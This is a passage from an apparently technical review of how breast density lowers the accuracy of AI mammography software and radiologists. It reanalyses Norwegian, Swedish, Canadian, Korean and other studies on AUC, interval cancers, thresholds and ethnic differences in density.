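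All the values are higher on the equal-variance curve, and the AI's are similar to the Swedish and Canadian ones. On this curve, the AI's AUC is 0.06 lower in category D than in non-dense breasts, while the radiologists' is 0.16 lower. The published AUCs fall by 0.07 for the AI and 0.14 for the radiologists, and on the d scale the drops are 0.69 and 0.93. However, the non-dense group had 18 cancers, of which the AI and the radiologists each found 14. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's published AUC in that group runs from 0.77 to 0.97, which is too wide to establish that the AI lost less accuracy than the radiologists.

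The AI's sensitivity recovered slightly between density categories C and D, from 63.6% (42 of 66 cancers) to 67.8% (40 of 59). This increase is uncertain, because if the AI had missed three more cancers in D, its sensitivity would have been lower there than in C. Its specificity fell from 93.6% to 91.5%.

In category D, Kwon and colleagues report an AUC of 0.80 for the AI and 0.68 for the radiologists, with a P-value of 0.297 for the difference. This P-value is not compatible with their confidence intervals, which are 0.74 to 0.86 for the AI and 0.62 to 0.74 for the radiologists. Those intervals imply a standard error of about 0.03 for each AUC. Even if the two sampling errors were always exactly opposite, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.06, and P would be about 0.05. Because the AI and the radiologists read the same mammograms, their errors probably go in the same direction,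 and P should be below 0.01. The intervals are as wide as expected with 59 cancers, so the P-value is more likely to be wrong than the intervals are. Kwon and colleagues also report P = 0.003 for an equally large difference among the mammograms that the software assigned to category D.

A significant difference in category D would mostly reflect false positives. The AI's specificity there was 17 percentage points higher than the radiologists', and its sensitivity was 7 points higher, so specificity accounts for about 70% of the gap between their averages of the two measures. Across all densities, the radiologists recalled 22.5% of women and the AI recalled 7.1%. The radiologists' rate was unusually high, partly because these were each woman's first mammograms in the study period. When Kwon and colleagues also included later mammograms, the radiologists' recall rate was 11.0%.

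### Where on the density scale accuracy falls

In the Swedish data, the AI's accuracy declined in fairly even steps. Its d fell by 0.30 from category A to B, 0.29 from B to C and 0.25 from C to D. In the Canadian data, most of the decline came between C and D. Graham-Knight and colleagues found that the AI's AUC fell by 0.03 from A to C and by 0.09 from C to D.

The 95% confidence intervals for the AUC in the Canadian study were 0.92 to 0.95 for B, 0.91 to 0.95 for C and 0.76 to 0.91 for D. (The abstract's interval for A, "0.94–0.91", is a misprint, since the upper limit is below the lower one.) The study included 136,700 women but only 40 cancers in D, and the interval for D is about as wide as that number would predict. Even so, the AUC in D was significantly lower than in each of the other categories (P = 0.002 for A, 0.009 for B and 0.02 for C). The drop in D is therefore probably real,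 although its size is uncertain.

Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a trade magazine, describes a study of 301,400 tomosynthesis examinations in which radiologists' sensitivity also fell most between categories C and D. Sensitivity was 92.8% in category A, 90.1% in B, 81.0% in C and 61.8% in D. The successive drops were 3, 9 and 19 percentage points, compared with 5, 9 and 21 in New South Wales.

One reason may be that studies place different shares of women in category D. The tomosynthesis study put 3.8% of its women there and the Australian one 2.9%, so category D in both studies contained only the densest breasts. Mastrianni and colleagues chose Libra cutoffs that put 9% in D, and their radiologist's sensitivity fell by about 10 points from each category to the next. Korean radiologists put 41.6% of women in D, and the AI's sensitivity in D was no lower than in C. The populations and programmes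 also differ in many other ways, so this explanation is only plausible. Even so, the different shares mean that a drop from C to D in one study covers a different range of density than in another.

Most women with dense breasts are in category C, so accuracy there matters more to them than accuracy in category D. In the Swedish data, C had more than four times as many women as D. If the Canadian result held, AI would do almost as well for most women with dense breasts as for women in category B. In the Swedish result, about a third of the total loss in AUC occurred between B and C.

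### Whether AI and radiologists miss the same cancers

If AI found the cancers that radiologists miss in dense breasts, the two together could be accurate even where each does poorly alone. Mastrianni and colleagues report that, among women with cancer, the correlation between the AI's scores and the radiologist's decisions was 0.60 in density category A, 0.67 in B and C, and 0.64 in D.

Because the radiologist only said yes or no, each correlation r corresponds to a gap in average AI scores between the cancers the radiologist flagged and those the radiologist missed:

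r = Δ × √(p(1 − p)),

where p is the radiologist's sensitivity and Δ is the gap in standard deviations of the cancers' scores. In category D, p is 0.519 and r is 0.640, so Δ is about 1.3. It is about 1.4 in C and 1.5 in A and B. So the cancers that the radiologist missed also tended to receive much lower AI scores, at every density. The slightly smaller gap in D might mean that the AI adds a little more there, but without confidence intervals it is too small to interpret.

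A correlation cannot show how many extra cancers the AI would find. The Korean study gives counts for all densities together:

| | AI positive | AI negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist positive | 79 | 21 | 100 |
| Radiologist negative | 17 | 26 | 43 |
| Total | 96 | 47 | 143 |

The AI and the radiologists missed the same 26 cancers. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 14 in common, so some kinds of cancer are clearly hard for both to detect. But the AI flagged 17 of the 43 cancers that the radiologists missed. A programme that recalled every woman flagged by either reader would have found 117 cancers, or 82%, instead of 70% with radiologists alone. It would also have recalled more than the 22.5% of women whom the radiologists recalled.

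The Canadian figures suggest a similar proportion. With one year of follow-up, sensitivity was 92.6% for radiologists and 89.4% for the AI. With two years, it was 83.5% and 84.3% respectively, and the difference was no longer significant. The second year mainly adds cancers that radiologists did not find at screening. If radiologists recalled none of the women with these added cancers, and the AI's threshold stayed the same, the AI must have flagged nearly four in ten of those cancers.

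*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 interval cancers individually. The AI had given 17 of them (37%) its highest risk score at screening, including 13 of 30 (43%) in density category B and 3 of 11 (27%) in category C. One would expect a lower proportion in the denser group if dense tissue hid the same tumours from the AI as from radiologists, but if one more of the 11 cancers in category C had received the highest score, the proportion there would have risen to 36%.

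Radiologists who reviewed the images afterwards judged that 19 of the 46 cancers were invisible at screening. This group included 12 of the 19 examinations with low AI scores, compared with 4 of the 17 with the highest score. The AI was therefore better at flagging cancers that were visible, which a more attentive reader could also have caught.

Among women without cancer, the correlation between the AI's scores and the radiologist's decisions was only 0.05 to 0.08 in the Swedish data, so the two tended to raise false alarms about different women. This helps programmes that want to use AI to rule out some of the radiologists' false positives, but it does not help find hidden tumours.

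### Calcifications and the mix of cancers

Radiologists and AI may each be better at finding certain types of cancer. Of the 35 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer still confined to the milk ducts) in the Korean data, radiologists found 31 and the AI found 23. Of the 108 invasive cancers, radiologists found 69 and the AI found 73. Ductal carcinoma in situ often shows up as calcifications, and Graham-Knight and colleagues found that their AI did worse on mammograms with calcifications (AUC 0.87) than on those without (AUC 0.92).

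Weakness on calcifications could contribute to the AI's loss of accuracy in dense breasts, where masses are harder to see and calcifications make up more of the visible signs of cancer. In *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography*, Ramli Hamid, Ab Mumin and colleagues (2025) recorded how 76 cancers appeared on mammograms at a Malaysian hospital. Masses accounted for 17 of 23 cancers in non-dense breasts but 15 of 53 in dense breasts, while calcifications accounted for 6 of 23 and 20 of 53. An AI that is weak on calcifications would therefore do worse in dense breasts even if it read each type of lesion equally well at every density.

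The effect is probably modest. Suppose an AI has an AUC of 0.92 for cancers without calcifications and 0.87 for cancers with them, at every density. If the share with calcifications rises from 26% (6 of 23) to 38% (20 of 53), the AI's average AUC falls by less than 0.01. By comparison, the Canadian AI's AUC fell by 0.12 between categories A and D.

Graham-Knight and colleagues also found a higher AUC on mammograms with architectural distortion (0.96) than on those without (0.92). This is surprising because distorted tissue is often hard to notice. A likely explanation is that someone had to see the distortion to record it, so the comparison would leave out faint distortions that nobody noticed.

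### Radiologists reading with AI support

AI that makes the same mistakes as a radiologist can still help by drawing attention to something the radiologist overlooked. Ramli Hamid and colleagues tested this by having two general radiologists and two trainees each read 434 mammograms, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with Lunit's software. Two thirds of the women had dense breasts.

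| Average of four readers | Without AI | With AI | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all women | 0.780 | 0.806 | 0.285 |
| AUC, dense breasts | 0.743 | 0.772 | 0.213 |

The gain was about the same in dense breasts as overall, and neither gain was statistically significant, but the abstract states that AI significantly improved the performance of all reader groups. In dense breasts, the AUC of one trainee rose from 0.700 to 0.796, while that of the most experienced radiologist fell from 0.781 to 0.739. Since everyone read first without AI and then with it, some of the average gain could come from practice.

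The study's sensitivity and specificity figures appear to be swapped. The results table gives one trainee a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 64.5%. With 76 cancers among 434 mammograms, that trainee would have called about 193 mammograms suspicious, but the distribution of ratings shows only 95. If the two percentages are switched, the trainee found 49 cancers and raised 46 false alarms, which adds up to 95. The other readers' figures fit the same correction. With the corrected figures, average sensitivity in dense breasts rose from 52% to 57% with AI and specificity stayed near 87%, so the readers still missed more than four in ten cancers.

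In an earlier Chinese study, *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence support system for breast cancer screening*, Bao, Shen and colleagues found that AI support raised readers' sensitivity and AUC overall. They concluded that the system was not yet suitable for every type of breast, giving dense breasts as an example.

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in which Gommers and colleagues found a consistent benefit across density categories. For extremely dense breasts, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 71.1% with AI and 60% without.

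AI support raised sensitivity by 11.1 percentage points in extremely dense breasts, compared with 6.7 points for all women. The proportional reduction in missed cancers was similar, however. The share missed fell from 40% to 28.9% in extremely dense breasts, a reduction of 28%, and from 26.2% to 19.5% for all women, a reduction of 26%. As with standalone AI, whether AI support helped women with extremely dense breasts more than others depends on whether the gain is measured in percentage points or as a proportion of missed cancers.

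The figures for extremely dense breasts are also imprecise. The trial's interval cancer rates and sensitivities imply about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. If a tenth of these were in extremely dense breasts, as in CSAW-CC, the 11-point gain would have a margin of error of about 21 points. The data would then be consistent with a true gain of zero or of 30 points.

Sensitivity rises when screening finds more tumours, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same, so the AI group's higher sensitivity doesn't mean that its interval cancers fell by as much. The AI group had about 82 interval cancers and the control group 93, a difference that could be due to chance. If the AI group had also had 93, its sensitivity would have been about 78%. Most of the gain therefore came from additional cancers found at screening, and radiologists may find some similar cancers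 in the control group at the next round.

The number of interval cancers in category D would be more informative for women with dense breasts. If a tenth of the cancers were in that category, there would be about 12 with AI support and 14 without. A trial would need many times more women to show whether AI support reduces that number.

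## Why some studies find little or no loss in dense breasts

Two Norwegian studies of Transpara, the AI system that scores examinations from 1 to 10, seem to contradict each other. In *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, Bergan, Larsen and colleagues (2024) applied the software to 99,489 examinations that Volpara had sorted into density categories. Among cancers that radiologists had found at screening, 84.0% in category A had a score of 10, compared with 94.7% in D. They concluded that the system performed well at all densities, "especially for extremely dense breasts". In August 2026, a team led by Marthe Larsen published the study mentioned earlier, in which a newer version was tested on 200,000 examinations and its AUC fell from 0.955 in category A to 0.857 in D.

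The new version has not become worse at reading dense breasts. DenseBreast-info's *Reduced AI Performance in Dense Breasts* reports that in the 200,000-examination study, the share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 was also higher in dense breasts (86.7% in category A, 92.7% in B, 94.6% in C and 93.3% in D). The same data therefore show both patterns. This share leaves out the cancers that radiologists missed and does not reflect how many healthy women also get a 10. The AUC takes both into account.

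### Leaving out the cancers that radiologists missed

When Larsen's team counted only screen-detected cancers, the AUC no longer differed significantly between density categories, AuntMinnieEurope reports. A tumour that dense tissue hides completely cannot be in this group, though it may be diagnosed later as an interval cancer. In the 200,000 examinations, the interval cancer rate was 0.5 per 1,000 in the least dense category and 3.1 in the densest. Leaving out interval cancers therefore removes more cancers per examination from dense breasts than from fatty ones, including the tumours that dense tissue hid best.

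The counts in the study by Bergan and colleagues show how much this matters:

| Cancers with a score of 10 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected | 68 of 81 (84.0%) | 328 of 369 (88.9%) | 185 of 200 (92.5%) | 36 of 38 (94.7%) |
| Interval | 3 of 9 (33.3%) | 30 of 81 (37.0%) | 42 of 80 (52.5%) | 12 of 25 (48.0%) |
| All | 71 of 90 (78.9%) | 358 of 450 (79.6%) | 227 of 280 (81.1%) | 48 of 63 (76.2%) |

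Among screen-detected cancers, the share with an AI score of 10 is higher in density category D than in A, and the same is true among interval cancers. Among all cancers together, the share is slightly lower in D. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, occurs because the AI scores interval cancers much lower than screen-detected ones, and interval cancers make up 10% of all cancers in A and 40% in D.

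The AUC for all cancers is an average of the AUCs for the two types:

AUC(all) = w × AUC(screen-detected) + (1 − w) × AUC(interval),

where w is the share of cancers that are screen-detected. The formula holds because every pair contains exactly one cancer, which is of one type or the other. It makes it possible to work out an AUC for interval cancers from studies that report only the other two values. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, reported both values for a different product, Vara. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, compared two versions of Transpara on the same 117,709 examinations.

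| AUC | Screen-detected cancers | All cancers | Interval cancers (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vara 2.8 | 0.974 | 0.921 | 0.75 |
| Transpara 1.7 | 0.949 | 0.908 | 0.76 |
| Transpara 2.1 | 0.976 | 0.928 | 0.75 |

Even if Transpara 2.1 had an AUC of 0.976 for screen-detected cancers and 0.75 for interval cancers at every density, its AUC for all cancers would fall from 0.953 in category A to 0.886 in D. That is about two thirds of the fall in the 200,000-examination study. The calculation uses the shares of interval cancers from the table by density, which come from other women, so it is only a rough guide.

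Interval cancers are more common in dense breasts largely because dense tissue hides tumours, so the fall is not a statistical artefact. A measure that excludes these cancers misses most of the effect it is supposed to measure.

Developers who test software only on cancers that radiologists found could mistake closer agreement with radiologists for a general improvement in detecting cancer. In the comparison of versions, the update raised the share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 from 87.1% to 93.5%, but the share of interval cancers with a 10 stayed at about 45%. Of the 200 interval cancers, 23 gained a score of 10 and 24 lost it, and both radiologists had read 20 of those 24 as negative. The new version also gave a 10 to 31.4% of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, up from 25.2%. The update seems to have moved the software closer to the radiologists' judgement,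 including their mistakes.

### Follow-up and cancers that never surface

The number of interval cancers is an imperfect measure of how many tumours were hidden. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers and judged that 8 had been clearly missed, 10 had shown slight but significant signs, 9 had shown slight signs that were not specific to cancer, and 19 had shown nothing. Those 19 probably include both tumours that tissue had hidden and tumours that did not yet exist at screening.

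A high AI score before an interval cancer also doesn't always mean that the AI detected the cancer. DenseBreast-info notes that 33 to 41% of interval cancers in the 200,000-examination study had a score of 10, and infers that current AI could reduce interval cancers by at least that much. But Bergan and colleagues cite a Norwegian review of 120 interval cancers with a score of 10, in which the AI had marked the right place in 93. Radiologists looking back could see some sign of cancer in 56 of those 93. If the same proportions held in the newer study, the AI would have pointed to a visible sign in only 15 to 19% of interval cancers, and 33 to 41% would be closer to an upper limit on the reduction than a lower one.

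The length of follow-up determines how many hidden tumours a study counts. In Dutch screening, which uses a two-year interval, radiologists' sensitivity was 85.7% in category A, 77.6% in B, 69.5% in C and 61.0% in D, according to *Volumetric breast density affects performance of digital screening mammography*. In the British cohort, with three years of follow-up, Payne and colleagues found 75.0% in A and 51.3% in D. Sensitivity fell by about 24 percentage points from A to D in both countries, but the share of cancers missed in D was 2.7 times the share missed in A in the Netherlands, compared with 1.9 times in Britain. A likely reason for the lower British ratio is that the third year adds many tumours that did not exist at screening, which lowers sensitivity in fatty breasts too. The programmes also differ in other ways, so the third year may not explain the whole difference.

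Short follow-up can make sensitivity look too high, because it leaves out missed cancers that are diagnosed later. The Korean study by Kwon and colleagues counted only cancers diagnosed within 12 months. If dense tissue hid a tumour that first caused symptoms in month 18, the negative reading would count as correct. This may be one reason why the AI's sensitivity was no lower in category D than in category C.

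Some hidden tumours cause no symptoms before the next screen, and others never cause any. If the next round finds the tumour, most studies count it as a screen-detected cancer of that round and treat the earlier examination as cancer-free. In *An Artificial Intelligence-based Mammography Screening Protocol for Breast Cancer*, Lauritzen, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues studied 114,421 Danish women. There were 791 screen-detected cancers and 327 interval cancers, and another 1,473 women had what they call long-term cancers. They counted these 1,473 women as cancer-free when calculating specificity.

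If the AI gives such a woman a high score because it has detected an early tumour, the study counts the result as a false positive. Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, examined the previous screening mammograms of 745 women with screen-detected cancers. Transpara gave 312 of them (41.9%) a score of 10, while radiologists had recalled only 41 at the time. These early detections are still rare compared with all false positives. Norwegian screening finds about 6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, so at most 2 or 3 women per 1,000 would have had a score of 10 one round earlier, compared with about 98 false positives per 1,000.

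A stricter rule for deciding who is healthy can remove most of these cases. For one of its study groups, *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* counted women with high AI scores as cancer-free only if they had two further negative screening rounds. But this rule could still count a woman as cancer-free if mammography kept missing her tumour. To count the tumours hidden at the time of screening, researchers would have to give every woman a test that depends less on density, such as MRI.

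### More false alarms at the same threshold

Even with interval cancers included, the share of cancers with a score of 10 hardly changes with density in the data of Bergan and colleagues. The loss appears mainly among healthy women:

| Score of 10 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer (sensitivity) | 78.9% | 79.6% | 81.1% | 76.2% |
| Healthy women (false positive rate) | 7.0% | 10.3% | 10.5% | 12.8% |

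The false positive rates are calculated from the published counts. In category D, for example, 812 examinations had a score of 10, and 48 of those women had cancer. The other 764 are 12.8% of the 5,984 cancer-free examinations. Sensitivity stayed about the same in dense breasts, but false alarms were much more common, with a false positive rate in D 1.8 times that in A. Bergan and colleagues note that specificity was lower in the densest category, although their abstract does not mention it.

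The scores in these real data shift as they did in the earlier invented example, except that only the healthy women's scores clearly rise. At the other end of the scale, 32.3% of all examinations in category A had a score of 1, compared with 18.0% in category D.

Dustler, Dahlblom and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of breast density on the performance*, found a similar pattern in another set of mammograms. Cancers had high scores whatever the density, while the scores of examinations without cancer differed significantly between density categories. They inferred that density does not affect the software's risk categories, but this does not follow. If scores rise only for examinations without cancer, they move closer to the scores of cancers and the AUC falls.

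Lunit's software shows the same shift as Transpara. With one threshold for all women, its false positive rate in the Korean study was more than twice as high in category D as in non-dense breasts. Radiologists show the shift too. In the Dutch data, their false positives rose from 11.2 per 1,000 examinations in category A to 23.8 in D, even though they also missed a larger share of the cancers in D.

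### The comparison with double reading

Before the large Norwegian studies, Koch and colleagues reported that AI was much more sensitive than radiologists in dense breasts. They used an older version of Transpara on mammograms from Stavanger, with 1,254 cancers and about ten negative examinations for each cancer. In category D, 76 of 94 cancers had a score of 10, a sensitivity of 80.9%. Two radiologists reading independently had found 59, or 62.8%. In category A, the AI was less sensitive than double reading (79.3% versus 93.5%). The study by Bergan and colleagues includes some of the same women, so the two studies are not independent.

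Those figures compare the AI and the first radiologist at very different false positive rates. Across all densities, the AI gave a score of 10 to 9.1% of women with a negative outcome, while the first radiologist flagged 2.4%. Koch and colleagues warn that recalling every woman with a score of 10 would mean a recall rate of around 10%, two to four times the usual Norwegian rate. When they raised the AI's threshold to match the first radiologist's specificity, its sensitivity across all densities was 68.3%, almost the same as the radiologist's 68.6%.

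They do not report matched results by density, but their two operating points allow an estimate. Under the normal model,

Φ⁻¹(sensitivity) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(false positive rate),

where b is the standard deviation of healthy women's scores divided by that of the scores of women with cancer. The equal-variance model sets b to 1. Here the points (9.1%, 79.9%) and (2.4%, 68.3%) give b = 0.56, which means that the scores of women with cancer are more spread out. The equal-variance model would have predicted a sensitivity of only 58% at the stricter threshold.

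Suppose that b is the same at every density and that the false positive rates by category are those from the study by Bergan and colleagues. The estimates at a false positive rate of 2.4% are then:

| Sensitivity | A | D |
|---|---|---|
| AI, score of 10 | 79.3% | 80.9% |
| AI at a false positive rate of 2.4% (estimated) | 70% | 66% |
| First radiologist | 83.7% | 60.6% |

The AI's lead over the first radiologist in category D shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 5. A sensitivity estimate based on 94 cancers has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the AI may not be ahead at all. However, the radiologist's false positive rate in dense breasts may have been above 2.4%, just as Dutch radiologists' rate was higher in dense breasts than their average. If so, a fair comparison would allow the AI more false positives in category D, and its lead would be somewhat larger.

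In this estimate, the AI's sensitivity still falls much less than the radiologist's from density category A to D. But much of the AI's reported advantage in dense breasts comes from a threshold that also flagged many more healthy women.

### A separate threshold for each density category

A programme that objects to the higher false positive rate in dense breasts could raise the threshold there. One that wants to find the same share of cancers in every category might have to lower it. The fitted curve gives a rough idea of what each choice would cost among the 99,489 examinations:

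| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One threshold (score of 10):** sensitivity | 79% | 80% | 81% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 7% | 10% | 10% | 13% |
| **Equal false positive rates of 9.8%:** sensitivity | 82% | 79% | 81% | 73% |
| **Equal sensitivity of 79.7%:** false positive rate | 8% | 11% | 9% | 18% |
| **Equal false positive rates of 3%:** sensitivity | 72% | 68% | 70% | 62% |

If the AI's false positive rate were the same in every density category, the loss in dense breasts would appear as missed cancers instead of false alarms. In category D, about 180 fewer healthy women would get a positive result, and the AI would miss one or two more of the 63 cancers. In category A, it would find two or three more cancers and flag about 560 more healthy women.

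To reach equal sensitivity in category D, the AI would have to find about two more cancers, which would mean flagging roughly 300 more healthy women out of 6,000. The curve is nearly flat at this point because most of the remaining cancers have scores typical of healthy women.

The row for 3% is closest to a real screening programme, since Norwegian radiologists recall about 3% of women. It is also the least certain, because it relies on extending the curve well beyond the observed threshold. Category D had 63 cancers, so its sensitivity has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points in every row.

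Separate thresholds that equalized the rates across density categories would not find more cancers overall. They would find an estimated 701 of the 883 cancers, compared with 704 at the single threshold, with about the same total number of false positives. The single threshold does slightly better because it flags more women in the denser categories, where cancer is more common. The cancer rate, including interval cancers, was 4.5 per 1,000 examinations in category A (fatty breasts) and 10.4 in category D (extremely dense breasts). Among women with a score of 10, 4.8% had cancer in category A and 5.9% in D. A positive result was therefore at least as likely to indicate cancer in extremely dense breasts as in fatty ones, despite the higher false positive rate.

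The same curve gives AUCs of 0.92, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.88 for density categories A to D. The fall of 0.04 is less than half of that in the 200,000-examination study, but its margin of error is about 0.07. The older data are therefore compatible both with no loss in AUC and with a loss as large as the newer study found. They do establish the rise in false positives, because that result is based on tens of thousands of healthy women instead of a few dozen cancers.

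### Studies too small to find a loss

Some studies that report "no effect" include too few cancers and use an incomplete reference standard. Riveira-Martin, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system*, tested an earlier version of Transpara on 17,777 screening examinations from one European institution and found an overall AUC of 0.92. They divided the examinations into quarters by volumetric density, found no significant differences in AUC, and concluded that the system's accuracy did not depend on density or the other factors they studied.

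The study had 114 cancers, or about 28 per quarter if they were evenly spread. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, the difference in AUC between two such quarters has a standard error of about 0.05. Even a true fall of 0.098, as in the 200,000-examination study, would have reached statistical significance only about half the time. The researchers also had no information on interval cancers, so examinations in which radiologists had missed a tumour counted as healthy. Their densest group was a quarter of the examinations, which dilutes any effect confined to the densest few per cent.

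"Consistent across densities" can also describe a comparison between screening with AI and screening by radiologists alone. Lauritzen and colleagues simulated a Danish programme in which the AI cleared examinations with scores below 5 and recalled women with scores above a high threshold, while two radiologists read the rest. They had chosen the high threshold using data from other women, so that the AI matched the radiologists' sensitivity. The simulated programme found 69.7% of cancers, compared with 70.8% for radiologists alone, and had slightly higher specificity. The abstract reports consistent results across BI-RADS densities, "although not significantly so for sensitivity".

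That study used the radiologists' performance as its benchmark. If radiologists find 80% of cancers in fatty breasts and 55% in dense ones, a programme that finds 79% and 54% would match them closely at both densities but still find a much smaller share of cancers in dense breasts than in fatty ones.

### Clearing low-scoring examinations without a radiologist

The simulation that Mastrianni and colleagues ran on CSAW-CC needs the same reading. They supposed that the AI would clear the half of cancer-free examinations with the lowest scores and that one radiologist would read the others. Researchers call this a rule-out use of AI, since a woman gets a positive result only if neither the AI nor the radiologist rules cancer out. They applied one AI threshold to all density categories:

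| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Specificity:** radiologist alone | 88.3% | 89.0% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| After AI clearing | 95.4% | 94.3% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| **Sensitivity:** radiologist alone | 81.8% | 71.8% | 61.2% | 51.9% |
| After AI clearing | 81.8% | 71.6% | 61.0% | 51.9% |

Having AI clear some examinations raised specificity by 4 to 7 percentage points and lowered sensitivity by at most 0.2 points, so it did almost no additional harm at any density. But AI used this way only removes examinations from the radiologist's workload and cannot find cancers the radiologist would have missed. The 30-point gap in sensitivity between density categories A and D therefore remains.

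Clearing also helped less in dense breasts, removing 61% of the radiologist's false positives in category A, 48% in B, 41% in C and 40% in D. Among healthy women, the AI's scores and the radiologist's decisions were almost unrelated, so the AI must have cleared roughly the same share of all healthy women in each category. A threshold that clears half of all healthy women therefore clears about 60% of those with fatty breasts and 40% of those with extremely dense ones. This is the same score shift as before, but with a different product and a different measure of density. In the study by Bergan and colleagues, the share of examinations with a score of 5 or less likewise fell from 66% in category A to 51% in D.

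The simulation assumes that radiologists would judge the remaining examinations exactly as they did before. Mastrianni and colleagues call this unlikely, because radiologists change their thresholds when cancer becomes more or less common among the women they see. Clearing half of the healthy women nearly doubles the share of cancers among the remaining examinations. Radiologists who know that the AI did not clear a woman may recall her more readily, which would reduce the gain in specificity and might raise sensitivity.

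Total recalls can still fall. After a Danish screening programme introduced AI, its recall rate fell by 20% and its reading workload by 33%, AuntMinnie reports. In RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*, the researchers note that results depend on the reading protocol, the radiologists and how they interact with the AI. Any change in radiologists' behaviour may differ by density, and the simulation cannot predict it.

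Bergan and colleagues considered using density to decide which examinations the AI may clear. If the AI cleared all examinations with scores from 1 to 7, radiologists would read 70.8% fewer examinations but miss 21 of the 688 screen-detected cancers. If it also cleared examinations with scores of 8 and 9 in density category D, radiologists would read another 1,268 fewer and miss two more cancers.

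These scenarios count only screen-detected cancers, which is reasonable for a comparison with current practice. Radiologists had already missed the interval cancers, so clearing those examinations would not add to the number missed. But the count is a poor measure of how safe a cleared woman is. In category D, 15 of the 5,235 women with scores from 1 to 9 had cancer (2.9 per 1,000), and 13 of those were interval cancers. In category A, the rate was 1.0 per 1,000. A woman with extremely dense breasts was therefore nearly three times as likely to have cancer after a negative AI result as a woman in category A.

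## Comparing ethnic, age and other groups whose density differs

If an AI is less accurate in dense breasts, it will usually be less accurate for any group of women in which dense breasts are common. A gap in accuracy between two ethnic or age groups may therefore come entirely or partly from density, or from something else that a developer could fix.

### How density varies with age, weight and ethnicity

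Breasts become less dense with age, especially around menopause, when glandular tissue shrinks. According to the review *Disparities in Breast Cancer Care*, 40 to 50% of women aged 40 to 44 have dense breasts (category C or D), compared with 20 to 30% of women aged 70 to 74. Hormone therapy after menopause keeps breasts denser. Density varies about as much with weight as with age. Dense breasts occur in 50 to 60% of women with a healthy body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) but in about 30% of obese women.

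Higher BMI lowers percent density partly by increasing the total breast area by which the dense area is divided. If two women each have 30 cm² of dense tissue, but one has a breast area of 100 cm² and the other 200 cm², their percent densities are 30% and 15%. The Libra cutoffs for the Swedish data would put the first woman in category C and the second in B.

Ethnic groups differ in density too. Among 3,392 postmenopausal women in *Factors Associated with Longitudinal Changes in Mammographic Density*, 61.6% of Asian women had dense breasts, compared with 49.4% of White and 36.7% of Hispanic women. The Asian group also had the largest share of women who were not overweight, and the Hispanic group had the largest share of obese women. The Korean women studied by Kwon and colleagues were young and slim, with an average age of 43.5 and an average BMI of 22.3, which helps explain why 87% had dense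 breasts.

Comparisons between Black and White women change when researchers adjust for BMI. RSNA's *Looking Beyond Breast Density* (2026) describes a study of 2,489 American women who had both mammography and MRI, in which 11% of Black women and 21% of White women had extremely dense breasts. But *Disparities in Breast Cancer Care* reports that Black women have denser breasts than White women after adjusting for age, BMI and other risk factors. In the British study *Sex steroids, growth factors and mammographic density*, percent density was 5.4 percentage points lower in Afro-Caribbean women than in White women of the same age. Adjusting for BMI removed most of that difference, and adjusting for reproductive history removed the rest.

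*Impact of BMI on Prevalence of Dense Breasts by Race and Ethnicity* (Kerlikowske, Bissell and colleagues, 2023) used data on about 2.7 million American mammograms from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium. According to the consortium's summary, White women were less likely than others to have dense breasts after adjustment for BMI, though the absolute differences were small.

A single adjusted figure can also hide differences within a group. In *Determinants of Mammographic Breast Density by Race Among a Large Screening Population*, overweight African American women were more likely than overweight White women to have dense breasts. Among women of normal weight or below, African American women were less likely than White women to be in density category C. BMI, age, reproductive history and the other factors in the study explained only about a third of the variation in density in either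 group.

Which group has denser breasts can also depend on the measure used. *Age and Ethnic Differences in Volumetric Breast Density in New Zealand Women* found that Asian women had a higher percentage of dense tissue than women of European descent, but a smaller volume of it. Density also varies among Asian women. Mariapun, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Ethnic Differences in Mammographic Densities*, measured 542 women in Malaysia and found significantly higher percent density in Chinese women than in Malay or Indian women.

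### Equal accuracy at each density, unequal accuracy overall

Two groups can have different AUCs even if the AI is equally accurate for both at every density. To illustrate this, take the stratified AUCs that Mastrianni and colleagues found in Sweden and apply them to two groups whose cancers fall into different density categories. For the AI, these AUCs run from 0.953 in category A to 0.859 in D, and for the radiologist from 0.924 to 0.783. The last two columns below give the density-adjusted AUC, which weights each category by its share of the group's cancers:

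| Where the cancers are | A | B | C | D | AI | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish women (estimated) | 11.0% | 40.1% | 39.3% | 9.6% | 0.911 | 0.856 |
| Korean women, graded by radiologists | 1.4% | 11.2% | 46.2% | 41.3% | 0.885 | 0.817 |
| Korean women, graded by software | 0.7% | 16.1% | 63.6% | 19.6% | 0.894 | 0.828 |

With the radiologists' density grades, the AUC is lower for the Korean mix than for the Swedish mix, by 0.027 for the AI and 0.039 for the radiologist. The radiologist's gap is larger because the radiologist's accuracy falls more steeply with density. The only difference between Swedish and Korean women in the calculation is how their cancers are distributed across the density grades.

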